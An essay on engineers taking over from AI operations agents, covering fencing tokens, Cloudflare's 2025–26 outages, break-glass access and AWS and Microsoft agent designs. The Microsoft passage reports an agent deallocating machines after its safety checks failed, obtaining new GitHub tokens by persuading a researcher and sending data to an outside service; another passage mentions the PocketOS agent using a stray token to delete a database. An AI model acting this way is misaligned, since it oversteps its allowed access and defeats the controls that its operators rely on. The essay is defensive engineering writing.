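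Without tokens, the checkout service would drop to four copies one minute after the engineer had raised the number. The engineer might suspect a reconciliation loop or conclude that the agent had restarted. With tokens, it does not matter whether the agent has crashed, is still running or has ignored an order to stop.

After receiving token 8, the engineer has to register it at every target before doing anything else, including reading the current state. In Kleppmann's original example, the target receives a new token only when its holder first writes, but an engineer may spend ten minutes inspecting the system before changing it. If the target has not yet received token 8, it will accept the agent's request at 14:03, and the engineer's understanding of the system will be wrong.

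*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* tested this distinction with a small program that tried to complete an operation after being ordered to stop. When the system only acknowledged the cancellation, the late operation went through in both runs. It also went through when the system stopped issuing new authority but left the target unprotected. When the target had a fence, it rejected the operation in both runs, and again in further tests with a restart and with a process working from old data. These few runs used one machine and no real cloud provider, so they demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure its reliability in practice.

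The idea is about two decades old. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that could give a lock holder a "sequencer" containing a number for that grant of the lock. etcd, an open-source store for data that programs share, includes a small demonstration of the problem in which a storage program rejects a client whose lease has expired.

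### Why a token for the lock would not have saved DynamoDB

Fencing tokens would have helped AWS only if they had numbered the plans rather than the grants of the lock. The delayed Enactor properly held the lock when it installed an old plan, plan 110. If AWS had numbered each grant, this Enactor would have had the newest number, and Route 53 would have accepted the write.

A target that compared plan numbers and rejected any plan older than the active one would not have let plan 110 replace plan 145. Route 53 applies either all the changes in an update or none of them, so AWS might have been able to add this check without any new features. It could have stored the active plan's number in a DNS record and begun each update by deleting that record, specifying the number the Enactor had read during its check. Suppose the delayed Enactor had read 109. By the time it wrote, the record would have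 contained 145, so the deletion would have failed, along with the rest of the update.

Such a rule also blocks deliberate rollbacks to an older plan. An engineer who wanted to restore plan 110 would have to reissue its contents as plan 146.

A takeover needs both kinds of protection. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design that gives each permitted action two numbers. The first, the authority epoch, goes up when the agent's permissions change, as they do when an engineer takes over. The second can go up when the reasons for allowing a particular action need to be rechecked, for instance because the target has changed since someone approved it. The component that enforces permissions rejects an action if either number is out of date. The design also prevents an agent from reusing an approval after changing an important detail of the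 action, such as which database to delete.

### What the target must support

A target can enforce a takeover with fencing tokens only if it meets several conditions.

- It requires a token on every write, including those from web consoles, scripts and old tools. Otherwise an agent can get around the fence by using another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token in an unrelated file.
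- It keeps the highest token in permanent storage. If a restart resets the number to zero, the agent's token 7 becomes valid again.
- It compares the token and makes the change in one indivisible step. If it approves token 7 and then pauses before writing, token 8 may arrive in between, which recreates the original race inside the target.
- It receives its tokens from a source that never repeats a number or goes backwards. Kleppmann objects to Redlock partly because its locks carry random values, which have no order. Jarmak suggests that for a modest number of agents, one reliable database is enough to keep count.

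A valid token shows only that its holder may write. The target should still check whether the change itself is acceptable, because an engineer with token 8 can also delete the wrong database.

A fence also doesn't stop actions that the target accepted before the takeover, unless the target checks the token again before each stage. If it doesn't, the engineer has to find and cancel those actions separately.

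Many existing services do not check fencing tokens. A team can put a gateway in front of such a service to check them, but this only works if every request has to go through the gateway. Chubby had a cruder alternative for programs that did not use its sequencers. If a lock's holder failed or became unreachable, Chubby waited for a set period before giving the lock to anyone else (Nakata, 2021, *Google Chubby Lock Service*). This gives late requests time to arrive, but someone has to guess how long they will take. A 60-second wait, for example, would have been too short for GitHub's 90-second delay.

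If a service can neither check tokens nor confirm that all old requests have finished, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* classes the result as "indeterminate", and waiting longer does not change it to a success. An engineer can repair such a service, but should first disable the agent's credentials there, and afterwards check that the repair is still in place.

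## Cloudflare's 2025 outages and the emergency access built after them

In October 2025, AWS's engineers repaired some of their own tools before they fixed DNS. Four weeks later, on 18 November, an outage at Cloudflare made it harder for the company's staff to reach the tools they needed. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. No AI agent was involved. The faulty file belonged to a machine-learning model, but ordinary automation spread the fault. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) gives the company's account, with times in UTC.

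### A file that alternated between good and bad

Cloudflare's bot-detection model scores each request on whether it probably came from a person or a program. A feature file lists the traits the model considers. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network so the model could keep up with new kinds of bots.

At 11:05, engineers began gradually changing access permissions on the machines that ran the database. On machines with the new permissions, the query also found the underlying copies of the tables it was reading and returned more than twice as many rows. The model normally used about 60 features, and the core proxy, the software that carries Cloudflare's traffic, had room for 200. The bad file exceeded that limit, and the proxy failed instead of ignoring the file, so visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

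Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it. The network could fail, recover five minutes later when a good file arrived, and then fail again. Internal faults rarely behave like that, so the team suspected a large attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its network, also went down. The timing was a coincidence, but it persuaded some of the team that an attacker was targeting both the status page and the network.

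When the output alternates between good and bad files, it is also hard to judge whether a repair has worked. If a quarter of the machines have the new permissions, each new file has a one in four chance of being bad. An engineer who tries a useless fix while a bad file is in place has a three in four chance of seeing the network recover within five minutes. Comparing when the network recovered with when automated jobs ran would be a better test, because only a few jobs are scheduled to run every five minutes.

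Eventually every machine had the new permissions, every file was bad, and the network stayed down.

### Replacing the file by hand

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and people start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two important services to an older version of the proxy |
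| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file triggered the outage |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files, and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

The team spent the first hour and a half on Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, because its errors looked like the cause of the outage. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but Workers KV was failing only because its requests passed through the proxy. At 13:05 they switched to the older proxy, which had the same bad file but stayed up. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots could turn away real visitors.

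To take over, the engineers stopped the automation that made and distributed the files, put a known-good file (an earlier version known to have worked) into the distribution queue by hand, and forced the core proxy to restart. If the automation had still been running, it could have replaced that file with another bad version within five minutes, much as Reddit's package manager reversed a manual setting. The engineers also tested the old file before sending it everywhere, which was wise because the same distribution system had just broken the whole network.

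By 14:24, stopping the automation could not restore service by itself, because the latest file was already bad. If someone had stopped it earlier, during one of the recoveries, the good file would have stayed in place and the network would have kept running. When a system alternates between working and failing, freezing it while it works can be a useful first step, even before anyone knows the cause.

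### Locked out of the controls

Cloudflare's customers change their settings through a dashboard. Most of it worked that day, but the login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, which failed to load. From 11:30 to 13:10, most customers who were not already logged in could not get in. Logins failed again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard until Cloudflare increased its capacity.

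Companies use another product, Cloudflare Access, to control who can open their internal applications. Most new logins to it failed until 13:05, but people with open sessions could keep working. During an outage like this, an engineer who logs out or restarts a laptop may not get back in. Cloudflare's debugging software added diagnostic details to every error, and there were so many errors that this slowed the network.

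Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products. In *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published that December, the company admitted that its security systems had kept staff from tools they needed during the November outage and another on 5 December. Some internal systems had also gone down with the network. Engineers call this a circular dependency, because staff must log in to repair the network but can't log in without it.

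### A kill switch that caused an outage

The 5 December outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Engineers were following the standard procedure when they used it to turn off an internal testing tool. The switch had helped in several earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule that starts another set of rules. It skipped the rule correctly, but other code then failed when it tried to read the skipped rule's result, which didn't exist. That error had been in the code for years.

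In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein strongly supports kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. A team should therefore test an emergency control on each kind of thing it can switch off. Testing an agent's stop button only on an idle agent doesn't show what the button does when three subagents are running and a Terraform apply is half finished.

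Access probably mattered here too. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the faulty change, but did not reverse the change until 09:11. The reversal took only about a minute to spread, so most of the outage passed while people were finding the cause, deciding what to do and reaching the right tool. Cloudflare does not say how much of those 21 minutes each step took.

### Stopping a deletion halfway

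Cloudflare's improvement programme itself led to an outage on 20 February 2026, described in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026). Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to other networks so that traffic arrives. Staff used to remove unwanted addresses by hand. Cloudflare considered this risky and replaced it with an automated cleanup task, which again involved no AI agent. The task was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank in the request, received the full list of customers' address blocks, and started deleting them.

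The deletions began at 17:56. Cloudflare paged the responsible team at 18:21, and an engineer stopped the task at 18:46. By then the task had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks, or roughly 22 a minute. If the rate was steady, stopping the task at 18:21 would have prevented about half of those withdrawals.

Stopping it left a partial change that had damaged customers in different ways.

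| What the customer had lost | How service returned |
|---|---|
| Only the announcement of the addresses | The customer could switch it back on in the dashboard |
| The announcement and some links between addresses and Cloudflare products | The customer could restore some addresses, but not others |
| The announcement and all of those links | Engineers had to rebuild the links and send them to every machine on the network |

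The last addresses came back at 23:03, more than four hours after the engineer stopped the task. Each of the three groups of addresses needed a different repair, but an inventory that listed only which addresses were offline would not have distinguished between the groups.

Restoring a known-good state was also harder in February than it had been in November, when engineers could replace one automatically generated file with an older version and lose, at worst, some recent tuning of the bot detector. In February the damage was in a database that customers edited and that directly controlled the network. Restoring an old copy of the whole database could presumably have erased legitimate changes that customers had made since. Cloudflare was already building a system to keep snapshots of the settings it applies to the network, separately from the customers' database, but it was not ready. With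 such a system, engineers can return the network to a working snapshot and repair the database afterwards. Customers cannot change their settings during the repair, but their websites stay online.

Cloudflare also planned a circuit breaker to stop unusually fast or broad withdrawals. It would have suited this incident well, because 22 withdrawals a minute is slow enough for software to detect the pattern and stop most of them.

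### What Cloudflare had built by May 2026

In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the programme. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. The company reviewed which tools its engineers need to see, debug and change production systems. It also built backup ways to authorise people for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April.

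Most configuration changes now roll out gradually through a new system called Snapstone, which monitors the network's health and reverses changes that cause problems. It can handle data files, such as the bot detector's feature file, and individual settings, such as the one behind the December outage.

Cloudflare also changed how its software handles a configuration it can't read. The software keeps using the last valid version where possible, an approach the company calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, it either lets traffic through with reduced features or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. In November, failing stale would have kept the old feature file in use without anyone having to insert it by hand.

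An old configuration is not always safe, though. An outdated bot file makes detection slightly worse, but an outdated list of authorised staff could let in someone dismissed that morning. Falling back also works only when the software can detect that the new version is bad. If a file is correctly formatted but has the wrong contents, Snapstone has to detect the problem from its effects on a small share of traffic.

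Gradual rollout can also slow down a repair. If a change passes through six stages of ten minutes each, a corrected file takes an hour to reach everyone. A team needs a faster route for emergencies, but a mistake sent along that route can again break everything at once, so the drill should include using the emergency route.

Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. The design makes that plausible, and the company has evidence of regular use, with one service going through more than 50 staged deployments in seven days. The evidence for emergency access is weaker. Cloudflare reports how many people joined the April drill, but not how many got into the tools they needed, how long it took or what went wrong. On 26 November 2026, outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026)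 recorded another partial outage of the dashboard and API. Customers can evidently still lose these controls, but the entry gives no cause and does not show whether Cloudflare's staff could still work.

### How break-glass access works

Break-glass access is emergency access that bypasses the normal login or approval path, and the organisation logs and reviews its use. The name comes from the glass pane people break to set off a fire alarm. At Cloudflare, break-glass access lets certain people gain extra permissions for urgent repairs.

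Suppose an agent changes a network rule at an online shop and cuts off the shop's login service. The engineers know which rule to restore, but they can't log in. They need an emergency account with credentials separate from their everyday ones and the agent's. This account should be able to disable the agent's identity, suspend reconciliation loops and restore earlier settings, but it doesn't need permission to delete backups or read customers' data.

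The account must also work without the system that has failed. The shop can check this by listing everything an engineer uses between receiving an alert and typing the first command: the paging service, the login, the second security check, the network connection, the password store and the instructions. A backup login that sends a code to an email server on the broken network won't work during the outage.

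Every use of the account should alert the rest of the team and create a log outside the affected system, where neither the agent nor the person using the account can alter it. If the log is unreachable, the organization must either refuse access or record the commands locally and upload them later. Recording them locally usually makes more sense in an outage. Colleagues can also use the log to see what the person has changed, which they need to know before they let the agent resume.

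Emergency access should expire, perhaps after an hour, or people will start using it for ordinary work. A signed token with a built-in expiry time can work while the central login service is down, but like the agent's 60-minute token, it may be hard to cancel early. Expiry can also interrupt a repair and leave another partial change, so the engineer needs a warning and a way to renew access during the outage. Afterwards, the team should replace the credentials and check what the engineer did with them.

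These emergency procedures need rehearsal because credentials expire, staff leave and services move. A good drill blocks the normal login and measures how long people take to stop the agent and restore one setting. It can also reveal, before a real outage, that the instructions are stored behind the blocked login.

A permanent bypass is risky because a thief or an AI agent could also use it. The PocketOS agent did its damage with an ordinary token, and an emergency token might have given it more power. A hardware key that someone must physically touch is much safer than a token stored on a disk.

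Choosing how many people get access involves a similar trade-off. If each holder has a 70% chance of answering within 15 minutes, independently of the others, there is a 9% chance that neither of two holders answers (0.3 × 0.3). With four holders, the chance that nobody answers falls below 1%, but an attacker has four people to target. Cloudflare decided that a handful was too few. That seems right for a company whose outages affect so many websites, provided that every use of the access triggers an alert.

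### Working without the agents

People with full access may also struggle if they depend on agents that have stopped working. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises companies to rank the processes that depend on agents by how much harm a failure would cause, and to write manual runbooks for the most important ones first. Each runbook should include the steps, the credentials, main and backup contacts, the expected time, and the conditions for returning to automation. AWS recommends storing runbooks outside the agents' infrastructure, with offline copies for whoever is on call, and ensuring more than one or two people can follow them.

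AWS also recommends deciding in advance when people should switch to manual work. Its examples are an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or five minutes in which the agents' infrastructure is completely unavailable. With clear limits, the people on call don't have to debate whether the situation is bad enough to switch. But these two limits would miss an agent that does the wrong thing without causing an error, as happened with Grigorev's `terraform destroy` and the PocketOS deletion. So a team also needs triggers based on effects, such as a plan to create a hundred resources when somebody expected six.

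AWS suggests talking through the runbooks every quarter and carrying them out twice a year in a non-production environment. The full drills also help people keep manual skills they rarely use. However, a test environment often has its own working login, so a drill there could miss the kind of circular dependency that locked out Cloudflare's staff. A team should also test the emergency login against production, even if the test only reads a setting.

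### What two official texts require

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance covers AI agents and other machine learning in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. The agencies ask operators to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set performance and safety limits that trigger the switch. They also ask operators to define a known-good state or limits for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to restore a backup, and to update their incident plans with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

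Reverting to traditional automation is useful because people don't have to do everything by hand. If an AI system adjusts the pumps at a waterworks, for example, the operator could return to fixed pressure rules. A cloud team could remove an agent and keep a simple autoscaler running. CISA also wants staff to keep their manual skills, and wants logs to distinguish the AI's identity from those of people and other machines. Its guidance is voluntary and covers operational technology, which includes the cooling and power equipment in a data centre but not most cloud software.

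The European Union's AI Act will impose legal duties, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them override or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't define a safe state.

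Stopping an infrastructure agent safely can require more than ending its process. In the online shop's half-finished database move, it would mean copying the missing orders or otherwise making the data complete. But an engineer who no longer trusts the agent won't want it to take another five steps before it stops. Separate software could finish or reverse the change instead, or the plan could include safe stopping points.

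This rule probably covers few agents that repair cloud services. For critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers AI used as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, because it directly protects people and equipment. It excludes AI that handles trouble tickets, optimises a network or otherwise improves the operation of digital infrastructure. An agent that restarts servers or changes databases seems closer to the excluded examples, even if its mistakes could take thousands of websites offline. However, these examples come from the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle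 what the Act means.

The rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026, when European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was last updated, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

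## What AI operations agents do and what they hand to the engineer on call

Once an engineer has used emergency access to get into a broken system, the difficulty of the work depends on what the agent could change and what it wrote down. In August 2026, teams at AWS and Microsoft described how their operations agents work. The arrangements differ mainly in who carries out a repair.

### A diagnosis 13 minutes after the alarm

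*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident at Kiro, the AWS coding agent involved in the December 2025 deletion. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI model served through Kiro was stalling partway through its answers. The team that runs the service has built its own investigating agent on Kiro's command-line version, which posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm.

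The engineer on call received a ticket that described the fault, confirmed that customers were affected, listed the explanations the agent had ruled out, and recommended what to do next. Each claim linked to the query behind it. The agent had not settled on a cause, because either a bug or a change in capacity could still explain the stalls. The engineer read the evidence and replied with one sentence saying whether to escalate the problem or fix the bug.

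A dispatcher program starts a separate agent session for each ticket. The agent gets an index of 107 playbooks and opens only the one that matches. Cheaper subagents collect data in parallel, and for difficult judgements the system queries models from three providers. If their answers differ, the agent gathers more evidence. A week before the Sunday alarm, the agent matched every error on another model to the isolated section of the service that had handled the request. Two sections accounted for 96.5% of the errors, which ruled out a general shortage of capacity and led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system.

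According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, and the team can require approval for the rest, which make changes such as adding a comment to a ticket. This percentage doesn't measure how much damage a call can do, and PocketOS lost its database to a single call. The agent's read-only access to AWS accounts is a stronger protection, because the agent can't use it to restart a server or delete a database. The agent also drafts new playbooks after unfamiliar incidents, and engineers review them before they enter the library.

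This agent leaves no partial change in AWS for the engineer who takes over. The engineer only needs to understand what the agent found, but someone still has to make the repair.

### Run modes in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can also make the repair. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) Microsoft's documentation describes two run modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes an infrastructure change and waits for one of its administrators to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change immediately and reports what it did.

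The agent's run mode determines whether it asks before acting, while its permissions separately determine which resources it can reach. It has read-only access until a customer grants it more. If it lacks a permission it needs, it asks a user for temporary access. In every mode, Microsoft blocks the agent from running delete commands and from using the service that stores passwords and keys.

The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but that setting applies only where a response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own. New incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so a team that follows this advice has to select it in each plan. Microsoft suggests starting in Review, watching for two to four weeks, and then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of repair the team always approves.

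An engineer who takes over by setting the whole agent to Review may assume that it will now request approval before every change, but a response plan set to Autonomous keeps acting. Removing the agent's write permissions is more reliable, provided colleagues know not to grant it temporary access when it requests it. Review mode also covers only infrastructure operations, so the agent can still send emails and post messages without approval.

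The quality of an approval depends on the evidence that comes with it. In Microsoft's example, memory use on a web service reaches 94% at 3:47 a.m., and the agent proposes a restart. It reports that memory has been climbing since 1:30, that nobody has released new code recently, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. This is enough evidence to justify a restart that might cause a minute of downtime, but it doesn't show why the memory filled up, and the restart could erase the information needed to find out.

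### Why Microsoft moved the controls outside the agent

Relying on past incidents has already led this agent to make a mistake, which Mehta (2026) describes in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. Microsoft had told the agent to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it went ahead because deallocation had been safe in a similar past case.

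Mehta describes three other failures. When the agent's GitHub login expired, it worked out the login process from its own source code, persuaded a researcher to complete a new login and saved the resulting tokens. When it was asked to read a screenshot and had no suitable tool, it sent the image to a free service on the public internet. It also found a customer's password in some code and stored it in its memory, with a note never to use it. None of these cases involved an attacker, and each step was a reasonable way to get the task done.

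Microsoft concluded that instructions and checks are unreliable if the agent can read or alter them, so its engineers moved the controls out of the agent's reach. Code written by the agent now runs in its own small virtual machine, which can contact only approved destinations. When a tool there needs to log in, it receives a placeholder instead of a real credential. A proxy outside the machine checks the request and adds a short-lived credential before forwarding it. Each placeholder can be used only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

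This design should also make takeovers easier, although Mehta doesn't discuss them. An agent that needs the proxy for every request loses access as soon as the proxy blocks it, unlike an agent that holds a 60-minute token. Requests already in transit may still go through.

None of this would have prevented the deallocation, because the agent had valid authority and used it wrongly. In production, Microsoft currently lets the agent read freely, requires approval for every change and prohibits deletions. Mehta considers this safe but crude, since it treats restarting a test server like shutting down an essential one. The team is building a separate guard that will assess the operation, its target and the evidence together, so that low-risk changes can proceed. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design.

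The argument for outside controls is convincing, but the controls have to cover every route to an action. Microsoft recently found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still possible through another. I would also not read the title literally, because limiting what an agent's environment permits also restricts the agent, and Microsoft still uses narrow permissions and human approval.

### Who carries out AWS DevOps Agent's plan

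AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents and writes a mitigation plan. According to AWS, the plan includes the repair, a way to check that it worked and a way to reverse it. Until 25 August 2026, the agent left the repair to someone else, but it can now make some changes itself if an operator approves each one.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested an agent on two deliberately broken networks. In one, a missing route had cut off a connection. After Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route and the application recovered. In the other, the agent found that a firewall rule had been deleted and planned to restore it, but AWS did not support that operation, so a person would have had to do it.

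The agent's permissions have two layers. The customer gives the agent a role that sets the upper limit on what it can do, and AWS's ready-made role is very broad. For each approved change, AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation and those resources, so an approval to add a route doesn't let the agent resize a database. The agent won't delete resources even with approval, and AWS tells operators to do that with their own credentials.

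In another arrangement published by AWS, DevOps Agent passes its plan to Kiro, which edits the files that describe the infrastructure and opens a pull request. After an engineer reviews it, the normal release pipeline makes the change. The sample setup limits Kiro to three files, forbids deletions and instructs it to change nothing if the plan is unclear.

An agent, the pipeline or a person may carry out a change, and whoever takes over needs to know which. The engineer should check the live system if the agent made the change directly. A change submitted through a pull request may be approved but still waiting in the pipeline, and stopping the agent won't stop it.

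AWS also wants agents to spend less time waiting for people. On 1 December it previewed Greenlight, which Wheatley describes as a service that turns a customer's rules into mathematical statements and proves that an agent will stay within them. Such a proof could rule out deleting a production database, but it can't show that a permitted repair addresses the right fault, because an agent might restart a healthy server without breaking any rule.

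### What a 17-week runbook trial measured

Some agents only advise. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a test of one such agent with eight engineers who ran a data reporting service. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is far weaker than today's models.

For the first eight weeks, the agent read each new ticket, searched the team's runbooks and logs, and posted a diagnosis with suggested steps. Its first comment typically appeared after 36 seconds. For the next nine weeks, a second agent also examined each ticket after it closed, comparing the first agent's advice with what the engineers had done. It then suggested changes to the runbook, but the engineers made all the decisions throughout both periods.

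The study covers 232 tickets but probably fewer incidents, because one incident could produce several tickets. The table sums the paper's weekly figures.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets from alarms | 68 | 135 |
| Average days open, alarms | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Tickets from customers | 9 | 20 |
| Average days open, customers | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook changes | 28 | 21 |
| Runbook changes per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

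D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in resolution times. That fits the later weeks of the first phase but not the study as a whole, because tickets stayed open slightly longer in the second phase. I wouldn't conclude from this that the agent slowed the team down, because one bad week accounts for half of the first phase's total for alarms, and another accounts for over a third of the second's. The study also has no figures from before the team started using the agent, so it can't show whether the agent helped.

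The second agent was supposed to encourage runbook updates, but updates per ticket fell by more than half. Busy weeks explain part of this, since engineers had less time to write, but they also made few changes in some quiet weeks. Over the 17 weeks, the runbooks grew by a third, from about 61,000 words to 82,000, but became slightly less specific by the study's rough measure.

The engineers liked the system and wanted to keep it, though D'Antonio and Xie acknowledge that their numbers are weak evidence. Their examples of failure are more useful. When a faulty internal library caused an incident that no runbook covered, the agent found a loosely related page that didn't help. An engineer solved the problem by intuition, then wrote a runbook for it. Engineers often need the most help with undocumented incidents like this one. In another case, the agent suggested checking a log file that did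 not exist, and a reviewer removed the suggestion.

### Finding evidence and explaining it

Palcuie's account of using Claude at Anthropic suggests why an agent can be excellent at one part of an investigation and poor at the next. He divides incident response into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, four steps borrowed from a US Air Force colonel. He considers Claude superhuman at observing.

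Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when Claude's service was returning errors and he asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it found a bug in the code that processes images. It then found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, and traced them to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created at nearly the same time. It told him to stop looking at the errors and treat the matter as fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and stopped there.

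Claude was much less reliable at orienting, which means interpreting the evidence. It repeatedly mistook the broken cache for a shortage of servers because requests and errors rose together. Palcuie could add a correction to its instructions, but this fixed only the case he described, and he expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause elsewhere. In March he concluded that teams could not trust language models to run incident response.

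Three months later, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) reported nearly the opposite from a large cloud provider's network. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The system resolves more than 90% of incidents without people when the type of failure is well understood. It takes minutes to do what took engineers hours. It made an unnecessary repair in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these repairs affected customers.

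These accounts are largely compatible. Malik's figure applies to familiar failures with tested playbooks, and Malik agrees that new kinds of failure still need people. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Malik's system looks for incidents that differ statistically from known patterns, and Palcuie's cache failure looked exactly like a familiar capacity problem. The agent that checks results might not catch the mistake either, because extra servers could absorb the repeated work and stop the errors while the cache remained broken.

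The 5% figure counts only repairs made when nothing needed repairing, so it also excludes repairs aimed at the wrong cause of a real fault. Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether the 90% is based on hundreds of cases or hundreds of thousands.

Developers would divide the work between agent and engineer differently. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 860 developers at Microsoft, 283 of whom answered questions about infrastructure and operations. Across all types of work, developers wanted AI to take over the tasks surrounding their craft but would not delegate the craft itself, often even where they thought AI could do it, because they felt responsible for the result. They also wanted agents to have strictly limited authority, give sources for their claims, and signal clearly when they were unsure.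 Opinions may have changed since the survey, but the last two requests are close to what an engineer needs when taking over from an agent.

### What a handover brief must contain

An engineer taking over from an agent needs to know within the first minute which requests are still running and what step the agent was about to take. *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recommends recording what information an agent saw, the rules in force, the model version, the explanations the agent rejected, its action and the outcome. Microsoft's audit trail for Azure SRE Agent stores the identity, operation, time, trigger and result. Both are useful for reviewing an incident afterwards, but neither list includes the requests still running or the agent's next step.

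A brief for a takeover should have seven parts.

- **Actions in flight.** These come first because they can change the system while the engineer is reading. The list should include approvals that nobody has answered. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how an agent pauses until someone approves or rejects a change and then resumes. A colleague who approves an old request an hour later could set the agent working again in the middle of a repair.
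- **Actions completed**, with the time and the previous value. "Raised the limit to 400" doesn't tell anyone what to restore.
- **Failed attempts.** A command that timed out may have half worked, and the engineer may otherwise try it again.
- **Evidence**, with a link to each query and the explanations that the agent ruled out.
- **Untested assumptions.** In Microsoft's deallocation case, this part would have said that two of the five safety checks had not run.
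- **The next planned step**, which may be essential, like copying the online shop's missing orders, or dangerous.
- **Means of reversal** for every change, including a plain statement where there isn't one.

The agent should update the brief after every action and store it where the engineer can still read it after the agent stops. If the agent writes the brief only on request, the engineer has to leave the agent running to get one.

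In this invented example, the service that sends an online shop's invoices starts failing at 2:06 a.m. An engineer takes over at 2:34 and opens the following brief.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| In flight | 2:31: asked the provider to enlarge the database from 4 to 8 processors. The provider accepted. The database will restart for about a minute, probably between 2:40 and 2:55. Found no way to cancel. No approvals waiting. |
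| Completed | 2:18: returned the invoice service from release 52 to release 51. 2:24: raised the database's connection limit from 200 to 400. |
| Failed | 2:27: tried to restart six worker programs. The command timed out. Three restarted, and the condition of the others is unknown. Did not retry. |
| Evidence | All 200 connections in use since 2:05 (link). Release 52 went live at 1:40 (link). Errors per minute: 310 before the return to release 51, 290 after (link). Disks healthy (link). |
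| Untested assumptions | Release 52 fails to close its connections. This is doubtful, because going back to release 51 barely helped. The retry queue holds only duplicates. No messages inspected. |
| Next planned step | Empty the retry queue, which holds 18,000 messages. Not started. |
| Means of reversal | Install release 52 again. Set the limit back to 200. Making the database smaller needs another restart. Nothing can restore an emptied queue. |

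The engineer now knows that the database will restart in 6 to 21 minutes and can avoid starting a repair that the restart would interrupt. The brief also shows that the agent was about to delete 18,000 messages without reading any of them. If they are unsent invoices, deleting them would have done more damage than the original fault.

### Checking the brief against the provider's logs

Even this careful brief contains a mistake. The engineer looks up the live connection limit and finds that it is still 200. The provider accepted the agent's request at 2:24, but this setting takes effect only when the database restarts, so the higher limit has not been tested. The coming restart will apply it together with the extra processors, and if the errors then stop, nobody will know which change helped.

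The provider's log also shows that at 2:22, a subagent raised the time limit for database queries from five seconds to 30, which the brief leaves out. Slow queries can now hold a connection six times as long, which may be making the shortage worse.

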